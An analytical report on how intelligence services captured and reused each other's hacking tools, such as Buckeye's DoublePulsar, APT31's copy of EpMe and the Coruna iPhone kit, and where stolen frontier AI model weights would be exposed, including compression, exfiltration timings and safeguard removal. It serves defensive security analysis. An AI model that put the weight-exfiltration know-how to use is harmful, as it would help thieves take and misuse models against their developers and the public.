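Buckeye, also known as APT3 or Gothic Panda, had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on American organisations. Researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, reported that the group used an NSA backdoor called DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016 and released DoublePulsar in April 2017, more than a year after Buckeye's first known use.

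DoublePulsar gives attackers a hidden way to send further code to a Windows computer. That code runs only in memory and keeps their access open even after they remove DoublePulsar. Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own program, which Symantec calls Bemstour. In September 2016 the group attacked another educational institution in Hong Kong with an improved Bemstour, which also worked on 64-bit computers and newer editions of Windows. Symantec saw Bemstour again in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam between June and September 2017, but DoublePulsar was public by then. Only the three attacks in 2016 are therefore evidence that Buckeye got DoublePulsar from a private source.

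Unlike the leaked copy, Buckeye's DoublePulsar had an extra layer of disguise and code for Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2. Symantec thought that DoublePulsar's original developers might have added the disguise, in which case Buckeye had a newer version than the Shadow Brokers did. Lechtik and Grossman (2019) concluded in *UPSynergy*, a study for the security company Check Point, that Buckeye had added the disguise itself. They thought the group had left the NSA's code almost untouched and wrapped it in a loader, a small program that decrypts the code and starts it, partly to conceal that it was using an American implant.

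The second reading seems better founded, because Lechtik and Grossman analyzed the loader and found that it used different methods from the NSA's. The loader also checks which edition of Windows it is running on, so it may explain the support for newer editions. However, Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar contained a short piece of code that Check Point had not seen in any other copy. The researchers assumed that the code was already there when Buckeye captured the implant, which is a small sign that Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers had different sources.

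### An exploit rebuilt from recorded traffic

Symantec did not know how Buckeye had obtained the NSA's code. It thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured, possibly while watching an Equation Group attack. It saw less support for two other explanations, a break-in at a poorly secured Equation Group server and a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing these tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Lechtik and Grossman then looked in Bemstour's exploit for signs of how Buckeye had obtained the code.

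The exploit needs two flaws. The first is in how Windows handles SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. An attacker can make Windows treat one kind of SMB message as another, which causes it to write the attacker's data outside the memory set aside for it. The second flaw reveals a memory address, which the attacker needs to find the important data in memory.

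An NSA exploit called EternalRomance used the same first flaw, but its second flaw did not work on Windows 8 or later. The NSA replaced the second flaw with one from another of its exploits and called the combination EternalSynergy. Buckeye instead found its own zero-day in the part of Windows that handles named pipes, which are channels programs use to exchange data. When a program asked for a certain file number, Windows returned a memory address instead. With that address, Buckeye's exploit had to write to memory only three times, compared with 24 for EternalRomance, although it was slightly more likely to crash the target.

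Lechtik and Grossman argued that a group with the NSA's actual exploit files would not have needed to find another zero-day. This is fairly good evidence that Buckeye did not have EternalSynergy, but weaker evidence that it lacked EternalRomance, because a thief could have stolen one file without the other.

Bemstour's network messages are better evidence. Programmers normally use a ready-made library to build SMB messages, but Bemstour's developers built every message by hand and filled many fields with fixed values. These included several session numbers, which should differ from one connection to the next, all from the same narrow range. The program also contained unused pieces of message headers, with numbers close to the others, and a stray line of text that looked like the name of a computer and its user. This makes sense if the developers had a recording of one particular attack and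 copied parts of it. DoublePulsar would have been in the same recording, since the attacker sends it to the victim over the network.

The recording could have come from a Chinese computer that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it, or from a foreign computer that Buckeye had already compromised when the NSA arrived. Lechtik and Grossman thought the Chinese computer was more likely. Once inside a Chinese network, the NSA would have used its exploits to move between computers, and anyone recording that traffic would have captured them. But they based this judgment only on plausibility, since a recording from a foreign computer would have left the same traces in Bemstour.

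CyberScoop's *How did a Chinese APT get a U.S. hacking tool* listed other possibilities. Buckeye might have set up a computer as bait, an ally with whom the NSA shared its tools might have carried out the attack, or another skilled group might have found the flaw independently and written the exploit that Buckeye copied. Independent discovery could explain the exploit but not DoublePulsar, whose code Buckeye reused almost unchanged. The evidence that Buckeye copied the tools from recorded traffic is good, though Check Point conceded that it "can't prove this beyond any doubt". The method was not unusual, since the NSA itself had captured another group's zero-day from tapped traffic.

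### Jian, the copy of an NSA exploit

The other Chinese group, APT31, which Microsoft calls Zirconium, had an exploit that gives a hacker with limited access to a Windows computer full control of it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to the group. Itkin and Cohen (2021) named the exploit Jian and showed in *The Story of Jian* that APT31 had copied it from EpMe, an NSA exploit. EpMe was one of four exploits of this type in DanderSpritz, the NSA's kit for working inside a compromised computer.

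The two researchers, also at Check Point, had been working through a list of Windows exploits that others had attributed to Chinese groups. Unlike the Chinese exploits they knew, Jian contained a table of settings for many editions of Windows. When they searched for other files with the same table, they found two NSA exploits from the Shadow Brokers' leak. One, EpMe, used the same flaw as Jian.

Two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen compared the programs in detail:

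- **Description of the computer.** Both programs collect details of the victim's system in a structure whose first nine fields have the same size and order, including one that neither program uses.
- **Layout in memory.** Both trick Windows with a set of fake graphics objects, which they arrange in the same positions, although the exploit would work with a different arrangement.
- **Arbitrary choices.** Both call a window "h", number a print job 5, and name a printer driver with the same two East Asian characters, which make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

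Itkin and Cohen wrote their own version of the exploit and changed the arbitrary values, and it still worked. Two teams would be very unlikely to make all the same choices independently. Both could have copied a common source, but the researchers looked for one and found nothing.

Jian's mistakes show that APT31 copied the NSA's exploit, EpMe, and not the other way round. The flaw never existed in Windows 2000, yet Jian contains code for that system. The NSA had a reason to write such code, because EpMe shared a module with a sister exploit, EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000. APT31 apparently copied the module without realising that this part was useless. Chinese exploit writers habitually use zero to mean an invalid service pack, one of Microsoft's large bundles of Windows updates. APT31's developers began to renumber the service packs this way but stopped halfway, probably because they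 feared breaking code that they did not fully understand. As a result, zero in Jian stands both for an invalid service pack and for a Windows edition with no service pack installed. One of their debugging messages also mentions an "overflow", a type of flaw unrelated to this exploit. The NSA, by contrast, had been naming its windows "h" since at least 2008.

Microsoft attributed Jian to a Chinese group, and the code around the exploit supports that attribution. The exploit was wrapped in several layers of code to hide it from antivirus programs, and Itkin and Cohen found the same kind of wrapping only in malware that researchers attribute to Chinese groups.

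| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The NSA has EpMe |
| 27 October 2014 | Date stamp on the copied exploit inside Jian |
| 6 May 2015 | Date stamp on the finished tool |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers appear |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft fixes the flaw |
| 27 March 2017 | Microsoft attributes the exploit to Zirconium |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers release DanderSpritz, including EpMe |

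Developers can forge date stamps, but a folder name in the file also gives the year 2015. Even if both dates are wrong, the Chinese exploit existed before the NSA's original became public, because Microsoft described it 18 days earlier.

The American defence company Lockheed Martin discovered Jian and reported it to Microsoft. According to the abstract of *The Story of Jian*, a later AAVAR conference talk, APT31 was using it against a company based in the United States, so the NSA's exploit was probably used against Americans. The victim may not have been Lockheed Martin, because according to a news report on Vulners, the discovery was part of the threat monitoring that the company provides to others.

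### How APT31 could have got the files

Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, wrote only that APT31 had cloned EpMe "one way or another". Itkin and Cohen concluded that the group had the exploit's actual files, in both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They proposed three ways it could have acquired them, without choosing between them: during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, during an NSA operation on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or by attacking the NSA's own equipment.

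The way EpMe works is consistent with its having been captured on a victim's computer. It runs after an intruder has got in, so the NSA had to put a working copy on the machine it was attacking, and anyone monitoring that machine closely enough could have saved it. If the machine was Chinese, "stole" is not quite the right word, since the NSA had sent the exploit there itself.

APT31 had both versions of the exploit, which complicates this explanation, because an intruder needs only the version that suits the computer. The group must have caught the NSA at work on at least two machines, or found a place where the agency kept both files, such as a staging server. But a server with EpMe on it would probably have held other parts of DanderSpritz too, and Itkin and Cohen saw no sign that the group had EpMo, which was also a zero-day at the time. Jian's developers misunderstood parts of the exploit,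 which is evidence against an insider having leaked it, because an insider could have explained how it worked.

It therefore seems somewhat more likely that APT31 captured the code during NSA operations than that it broke into the agency. The difference is small because APT31 may have used other stolen tools without anyone noticing. The code doesn't show whether the capture happened on a Chinese target's network or on that of a victim that both had hacked.

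### Reuse after a public dump

Once hacking tools are public, their reuse does not show whether one service stole from another. For example, within weeks of the Shadow Brokers releasing the EternalBlue exploit, somebody used it to spread WannaCry, the ransomware that hit computers around the world in May 2017.

Spies had learned to use such dumps by then. In 2015 an intruder published the internal files of HackingTeam, an Italian spyware seller, including zero-day exploits and the source code of its main product. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu write that the spying group DarkHotel was using one of the exploits within days. Another group, which they call Dancing Salome, used the implant itself, which was harder to reuse. It targeted foreign ministries, think tanks and Ukraine, which suggests that it worked for a state, though they do not say which.

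Two of Dancing Salome's files appeared on a malware-scanning website in January and February 2016, one uploaded from Poland and one from Russia. They were Word documents about conferences on the South Caucasus, and each contained HackingTeam's "Scout", a first implant that customers used to check that they had reached the right person. HackingTeam marked every implant with a code for the customer's licence so that it could trace leaked samples. The dump included a tool for reading these codes. Dancing Salome's code belonged to the licence that HackingTeam's own engineers used to demonstrate the product. A paying customer would have had a different code, so the group had most likely compiled the published source code itself, which was much cheaper than buying the system.

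ScarCruft, the group that researchers once confused with DarkHotel, reused an exploit without needing a dump. In May 2016 it attacked South Korean targets with an exploit copied from known samples of FinFisher, another commercial spyware product. It changed the code slightly and inserted its own web address. When spies use an exploit widely enough for researchers to catch it, any other service that reads malware samples can copy it.

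### Coruna and the trade in exploits

Three groups in turn had a kit of iPhone exploits called Coruna in 2025. Google's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits, which combine into five complete ways to take over a phone when its owner opens a web page. They target iOS 13, released in September 2019, through iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

Google captured the first parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian spying group hid the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites, which delivered them only to selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, a criminal group working from China put the kit on a large number of fake financial websites and used it against any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone. The group added its own malware, which searched the phones for cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases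 that unlock them.

The exploits contain extensive notes in native English. Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told the news site TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Both spoke anonymously, but they knew Trenchant's iPhone tools, and their account fits the notes.

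Google called it "unclear" how the kit spread, though it suspected a market in second-hand zero-day exploits. Journalists and Schneier pointed to the criminal case of Peter Williams, Trenchant's former general manager. He had pleaded guilty to selling stolen tools to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, according to VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies*. A court sentenced him to several years in prison, as TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* reports. Such a sale would explain how Russian spies got an American kit, but Schneier described TechCrunch's account of the loss as speculation, and the link to Williams rests on his job at Trenchant and his sale to a Russian broker.

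It would also not explain how the Chinese criminals got the kit. On at least one occasion they deployed a debug version, with the developers' internal code names still readable. Visitors to a hacked website would normally receive only the disguised version, so the criminals or their supplier probably received files from closer to the developers, rather than just saving the exploits from the Ukrainian websites. This supports Google's idea of a market.

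If an insider sold Coruna, no intelligence service needed to tap or enter another's operation to get it. An insider is the leading explanation for Coruna, although Symantec considered it one of the less likely explanations for Buckeye. The difference is perhaps because more people handle a private company's tools and the exploits can be sold.

### What a thief needs in order to reuse a tool

Reusing a stolen tool takes less skill when the thief has more of it. Buckeye apparently had only a recording, and its developers had to work out several undocumented structures in more than one edition of Windows before they could rebuild the exploit. Lechtik and Grossman thought this still took a fraction of the resources the original had required. APT31 had the finished program and made it work without fully understanding it. The criminals who used Coruna had a complete kit and only had to host it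 and attach their own malware. Some of that malware contains comments that look as if a chatbot wrote them.

A stolen exploit is also useful only if the thief's targets run the software it attacks. One of the three other exploits in the NSA's set with EpMe worked only on Windows 2000, which was very old by 2013. EternalRomance was of little use against Windows 8, and Buckeye's developers evidently cared about this, since they named their project "SMB_FOR_ALL". EpMe was useful only to someone who already had access to the computer. A service has the best chance of a match when it steals from a rival with similar targets, and that rival is also the most likely to be watching the same networks.

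A state that steals exploits must also use them quickly, because they lose their value. The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in how briefly they can cause harm. That period depends on the flaw, the access the weapon needs, what it does once inside, and the attacker and defender. He thinks this favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing weapons that no longer work.

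A cyberweapon can work more than once, although some people have concluded that it can't. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, that before a weapon stops working, the victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw and take the weapon apart, and then somebody has to write a patch and install it.

The Chinese cases took by far the longest to notice. The flaw that EpMe exploited stayed unpatched for more than three years after the NSA wrote the exploit and more than two years after APT31 copied it. Buckeye's own zero-day went unpatched for almost three years, from its first known use in March 2016 until Microsoft's patch on 12 March 2019. Symantec had reported it only six months before the patch. In March 2017, less than a year after that first use, Microsoft fixed the flaw that both Buckeye and EternalRomance exploited,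 along with others that the NSA had been exploiting.

A patch blocks the exploit for both the owner and the thief, so each depends on the other's caution. When Lockheed Martin caught APT31's tool Jian, the NSA lost EpMe too, although it would have lost the exploit to the Shadow Brokers a month later anyway. An agency can avoid this risk only by not using its tools. In 2019, Major General Karl Gingrich of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, told reporters that protecting tools was a priority, but that "once you have used the tool, it's out there", according to CyberScoop. Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may be one reason states use them less than they use spying tools.

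An exploit still works on devices that have not been patched. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest flaw that Coruna used to get into phones, 13 months before Google first saw the kit. All three of its known users in 2025 were therefore relying on people who had not updated their phones. That suited criminals, who could rob anyone, better than spies who needed a particular official's phone. Symantec found a copy of Bemstour compiled 11 days after Microsoft fixed the zero-day that Bemstour exploited, so the tool's developers evidently still expected to find unpatched computers.

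Implants stay useful longer than exploits because most of them do not depend on a software flaw. Dancing Salome's victims only had to click on something in a Word document, and the code still worked months after the dump. An unknown group was using Buckeye's DoublePulsar as late as September 2018, more than a year after Buckeye's familiar malware had disappeared. Antivirus companies can shorten an implant's life by learning to recognise it, but no patch or antivirus signature can disable a stolen copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

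### What the known cases leave out

Researchers can find a stolen tool only if the thief uses it and somebody detects it, so they miss cases where a service keeps a rival's exploit in reserve or studies it to protect its own computers. In *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, a press release on Scoop, Symantec called Buckeye the first case it had seen of hackers recovering unknown tools used against them and using them on others. People had discussed the idea for years, so the lack of examples before 2019 may have been due more to limited evidence than to the rarity of the practice.

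Researchers also usually need the original tool to recognise a stolen one. Microsoft had Jian in 2017 and reasonably took it for Chinese work. Itkin and Cohen could correct this only because the Shadow Brokers had published EpMe. Symantec likewise knew DoublePulsar from the leak. Without the leak, both cases would probably look like Chinese groups using good exploits of their own. Researchers have no comparable collection of tools from the main Russian or Chinese services, so they could easily mistake a captured Chinese exploit in an American operation for an American one. That bias makes the NSA look like the main victim. The one exploit the NSA is known to have captured appears only in the staff discussion thread, and no outsider has matched it with its author.

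Careful copying is also harder to detect. Itkin and Cohen identified Jian as a copy from arbitrary values that a more thorough programmer would have quickly changed. Buckeye rebuilt its exploit so extensively that it might have passed for an independent discovery if DoublePulsar had not been attached.

Matching a reused tool to its original can take years, even when the original is public. EpMo had been available for download for almost four years before Itkin and Cohen described it. They came across it only because they had started with a different Chinese exploit and Jian was next on their list.

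## Where stolen model weights would be exposed in the thief's networks

No government, court or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Any account of what would happen to a stolen copy in the thief state's networks therefore has to rely on precedent, mainly the documents and hacking tools that intelligence services have taken from each other. Some of these precedents fit weights well, but others fit badly because weights take up far more space than what services usually steal, and the thief state can use them without sending them anywhere.

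### Theft of weights, theft of designs and copying through outputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. Models have leaked, however. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, knew of one or possibly two leaks of models that were then among the best. It cited news reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. No state is known to have been behind either leak.

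The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND points out that most advanced hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone notices. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A government that discovered a theft might also prefer to secretly watch the thief, as the NSA did with the hackers in the UN's network.

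The nearest case from 2026 involves criminals. Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, and in early October somebody used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The company found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were presumably customers' models still in training, so the intruders may well have obtained some weights, though these would be worth much less than a frontier laboratory's. Investigators blamed a well-known group that hacks for money, Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

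Theft of a company's code and designs has reached the courts. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not its model weights. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Hackers have taken such material too. The group that broke into Google in 2009, which the NSA's signatures covered, was able to alter the company's source code, according to a report that RAND cites.

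Designs are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study, notes that some ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that the rest are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Weights are one very large set of numbers, which a company can keep in a few places.

In the third kind of copying, distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers without taking its weights. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that this is "not inherently nefarious", because the big AI companies routinely do it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting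 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes companies extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, each about three quarters of a word) since at least late 2024. In it, the agencies accuse Moonshot AI, for example, of using answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The three agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than saying it directed them. Distillation also gives the copier only a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and it works only as long as the original's owner keeps answering the copier's requests. Like hacking operations, it can be exposed through intermediaries. The companies sent many of their requests through "transfer stations", and anyone who tapped one could collect the same answers without paying for them.

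### RAND's levels of attacker and security

RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* has become the standard framework for discussing weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) to match each.

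| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
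| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The last two levels differ mainly in how much a state is prepared to spend. RAND estimated that the leading states can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations, each of which might last years and cost up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

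The experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens.

RAND wrote its security levels for AI companies, but they apply just as well to a state that has stolen a model. Some of the world's most capable intelligence services are trying to enter that state's networks. If one of them made the stolen model a top priority, the state would need something like SL5 to protect it.

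The thief state could protect the model more easily than the laboratory could. RAND says that commercial models are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach them online at any time, whereas a state can limit a stolen model to a few officials in one building. A state also already has classified networks, and RAND's SL5 security level calls for about the same protection that the United States gives its most secret intelligence. But such protection sometimes fails. RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include the NSA's loss of its hacking tools and the CIA's loss of its own, which WikiLeaks had obtained by 2017.

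### Security standards and laboratories since 2024

Several groups have since tried to turn the top level into something a company could build. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for AI data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach that level. RAND has also studied how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, as a guide to enforcing them at AI companies.

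Other researchers have worked on limiting the data that leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes get out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes moving from SL3 to SL4 by checking what a model sends out. It aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

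The laboratories are well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment. Anthropic is among the more explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its ASL-3 standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left theft by "state-level adversaries" to a higher standard that it expected to need later. The reviewers also criticised the company for setting no measurable threshold for its security.

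Careless storage makes theft easier. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected the practice to fade. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, listed protection from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that developing such protection could take many years. So until then, a capable state that wanted a frontier model's weights would have a fair chance of getting them.

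### How long a terabyte takes to move

The size of the weights is their best natural protection. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make it up), stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it over a network connection would take about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second (100 Mbit/s), 9 days at 10 Mbit/s and 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

A thief can shrink the file by rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Developers already do this to make models cheaper to run, and moderate rounding does little damage. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) went much further, compressing weights more than sixteenfold with little loss of quality. It did this by dropping the usual requirement that the compressed model run efficiently, since a thief needs the small file only for the transfer and can decompress it afterward.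 Sixteenfold compression reduces weights in the common 16-bit format to one bit per parameter.

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 44 hours | 19 days | 185 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 11 hours | 5 days | 46 days |
| 1 | 125 GB | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A theft of weights is easier to notice where little data normally leaves the network. A laboratory that mostly sends out text sends relatively little, since a token takes about four bytes and one terabyte therefore equals roughly 250 billion tokens of plain text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses very well and weights less so, which lets defenders set tighter limits without hurting customers. To make the theft of a one-terabyte file take a whole year, a laboratory would have to keep unexplained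 outgoing data below about 250,000 bits per second. For the 125-gigabyte version, the limit would be about 32,000, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits work at all and how much they would harm legitimate use.

The same terabyte is much less conspicuous outside the laboratory. It is about as much data as 300 hours of high-definition film, and hosting companies carry that much all the time. Lumen could tell how much data Turla was receiving from Afghan computers only because it was already watching the servers involved. An intelligence service with cable taps would likewise need a reason to look at one particular transfer, which it might have if it already followed the hackers or if the laboratory had reported the theft.

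A second thief also has to consider how long it would take to transfer the weights out of the thief state's network. The published cases of fourth-party collection offer little guidance, because the hauls with reported sizes were much smaller than a set of model weights. The contents of the government hacker's computer published in Phrack came to 8.9 gigabytes, which would take 12 minutes to transfer at 100 Mbit/s.

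However, the thief state may have compressed the weights to get them out of the laboratory, in which case a second thief who finds the compressed file also has only 125 gigabytes to move. Size hardly matters inside a building, because a network running at 10 billion bits per second moves a terabyte in 13 minutes and a disk that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket.

### From the laboratory to the staging server

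RAND warns that strong security around the weights is useless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A theft creates such copies, probably several, starting with those on the relays and staging servers the thief state uses to transfer the file to its own networks.

The closest precedent for intercepting weights in transit is the NSA's collection of files that Chinese hackers were moving out of the UN and out of the Indian embassy in Beijing. But the hackers in the UN case disguised their files with little more than a shuffled alphabet. A state moving something as valuable as a frontier model would surely encrypt it properly, so a tap would record a terabyte of unreadable data.

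A recording like that could still show the collecting service that a very large file had gone to a particular address at a particular time. The service would then target that address for active collection. TAO did roughly this against BYZANTINE CANDOR.

Turla's copying of Indian military files from Pakistani servers is a closer precedent for the staging server. The files were on a computer that neither the victim nor the thief state's headquarters was guarding. However, a staging server only has to store the weights, so they could remain encrypted there while the key stays at home. The Pakistani operators were also far less careful than the hackers a leading state would choose to steal weights.

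A staging server would also not hold the weights for long. At 100 Mbit/s the one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours to arrive and another 22 to leave, and the operators could delete it as soon as it reached their home network. A second thief would therefore need access to the server beforehand. Turla had this on some of the Pakistani servers, but probably only because it could already read the group's files, and few services can read the files of each other's best teams.

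### The intelligence archive

After bringing the weights home, the service that stole them would decrypt the file, check it and keep at least one copy. The closest public precedent for stealing that copy from a major service is the Dutch access to Russia's SVR, which gave a smaller service American government files that the SVR had stolen.

The resemblance is still limited. The AIVD got in through the network of a single hacking team, and the public record does not show whether it reached the SVR's central archive or only copies that the hackers and analysts were using. The SVR also had to keep its stolen emails where analysts could search them every day. A backup copy of a model's weights doesn't need to be opened for months at a time, so a service can keep it on a disk in a safe.

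RAND lists ways into networks with no outside connection among the methods states have used, and Stuxnet reached Iran's nuclear programme even though the programme was an obvious target. The NSA and CIA losses show that an agency's secrets can get out in bulk. Stuxnet, however, was built to destroy machines and did not have to bring a terabyte of data out. The weights are probably safest in the archive, but to use the model, the service has to copy them somewhere less protected.

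### Contractors and national laboratories

An intelligence service is unlikely to employ enough engineers to run a foreign model well, let alone improve it, so it would probably give a copy to an AI company, an arms manufacturer or a national research laboratory. Each would have its own staff, suppliers and network, with security chosen for its ordinary work.

There is plenty of evidence that rival services get into contractors' networks. Chinese hackers repeatedly stole files from American defence contractors, and Libroot found signs that the NSA had hacked the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco. As with stolen weights held by a contractor, a government had trusted a company with secrets that another government wanted. But these companies were holding their own work or their customer's. No public case involves a contractor that lost something its government had stolen abroad.

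Research institutes have attracted many spies, most notably the institute that housed the computer known as the Magnet of Threats. There is less evidence that national laboratories have. The fast16 tool was designed to corrupt the kind of engineering calculations these laboratories perform, so a state had evidently considered how to get into their computers. But the tool was built for sabotage, and nobody has shown which laboratory, if any, it reached.

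More people would also be able to make a copy. The NSA tools that Nghia Hoang Pho took home apparently reached Kaspersky, and reportedly Russian spies as well. A contractor's engineer who took a stolen model home on a disk to test it could cause a similar chain of losses. Some insiders will steal for money, like the Trenchant manager who sold tools to a Russian broker. The experts who wanted access limited to the low tens of people had AI companies in mind, but their argument is at least as strong for a state that passes stolen copies around.

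### The computers that run the model

While the model runs, its weights must be in a computer's memory, normally unencrypted. RAND's experts saw great promise in confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even during use, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for work on this scale. A few large servers are enough for a small group of users, but to serve a whole ministry or run thousands of copies at once, a state needs a cluster of many machines and the technicians and suppliers who keep it running.

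The break-ins at Fireworks AI are the best available precedent for this stop. In the second, intruders attacked an outside cloud company that hosted the research machines on which Fireworks was developing its systems. On 24 October they used that company to reach the machines and ran their own program on them, according to Greig. The report of "incomplete models" comes from the other incident, earlier that month.

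Fireworks is a good comparison for the machines but a poor one for everything else, because it is a commercial company that thousands of customers reach over the internet and its intruders were after money. No public case shows one intelligence service copying model weights from another state's cluster. A state could run a stolen model on machines with no outside connection, but that would make the model less useful. A model that writes reports needs current documents, and one that hacks foreign networks needs a connection to them.

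A state could limit how much data passes through such a connection while keeping it open. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a design in which the most capable model answers questions in very few bits, and a weaker model in front of it writes the full text. The design is meant for AI companies, but a state could also use it to protect a stolen model. A second thief who broke into the outer system would then find only the weaker model's weights.

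A rival with access to the cluster might not need to take the weights, because it could use the model there. Google's investigators have described "LLMjacking", a crime in which hackers use a company's access to AI models and leave the company to pay. Greig reported that some victims ran up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. A service that quietly did the same in a thief state's cluster would be doing what the NSA's slides call sharing the victim, and it would not have to move a terabyte of data. Anyone who measured how busy the machines were could see this use, so the service could not do much without being noticed.

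### Weights compared with exploits and documents

Using an exploit exposes it to capture, because it has to reach the victim's computer. Buckeye and APT31 probably captured their NSA exploits in use, without entering the agency's own network. Nobody can capture weights that way. If a state used a stolen model to write deceptive emails or malware, the target would receive only that output, and the weights would stay in the state's own network.

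A second thief must therefore get into a place where a copy is kept or recruit somebody who works there, so most known cases of reused hacking tools are poor guides to what would happen with weights. Operations in which one service entered another's machines, such as the AIVD's and Turla's, are better guides, but there are fewer of them.

The original owner would also be much less likely to find out. Lockheed Martin caught Jian because APT31 was using it against an American company. A state that ran a stolen model for its own analysts would leave outsiders nothing to examine. RAND considers unmonitored use of stolen weights entirely feasible, and names only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture as requirements. It put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of that time, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights.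 *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards, since many of them are in the weights themselves.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers a partial remedy, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights that would identify a copy. It would work much like the licence codes in HackingTeam's implants. The watermark can help only once somebody obtains the copy or something that reveals the mark. It could be most useful if the original owner's intelligence service broke into the thief state's network and needed to know whose model it had found.

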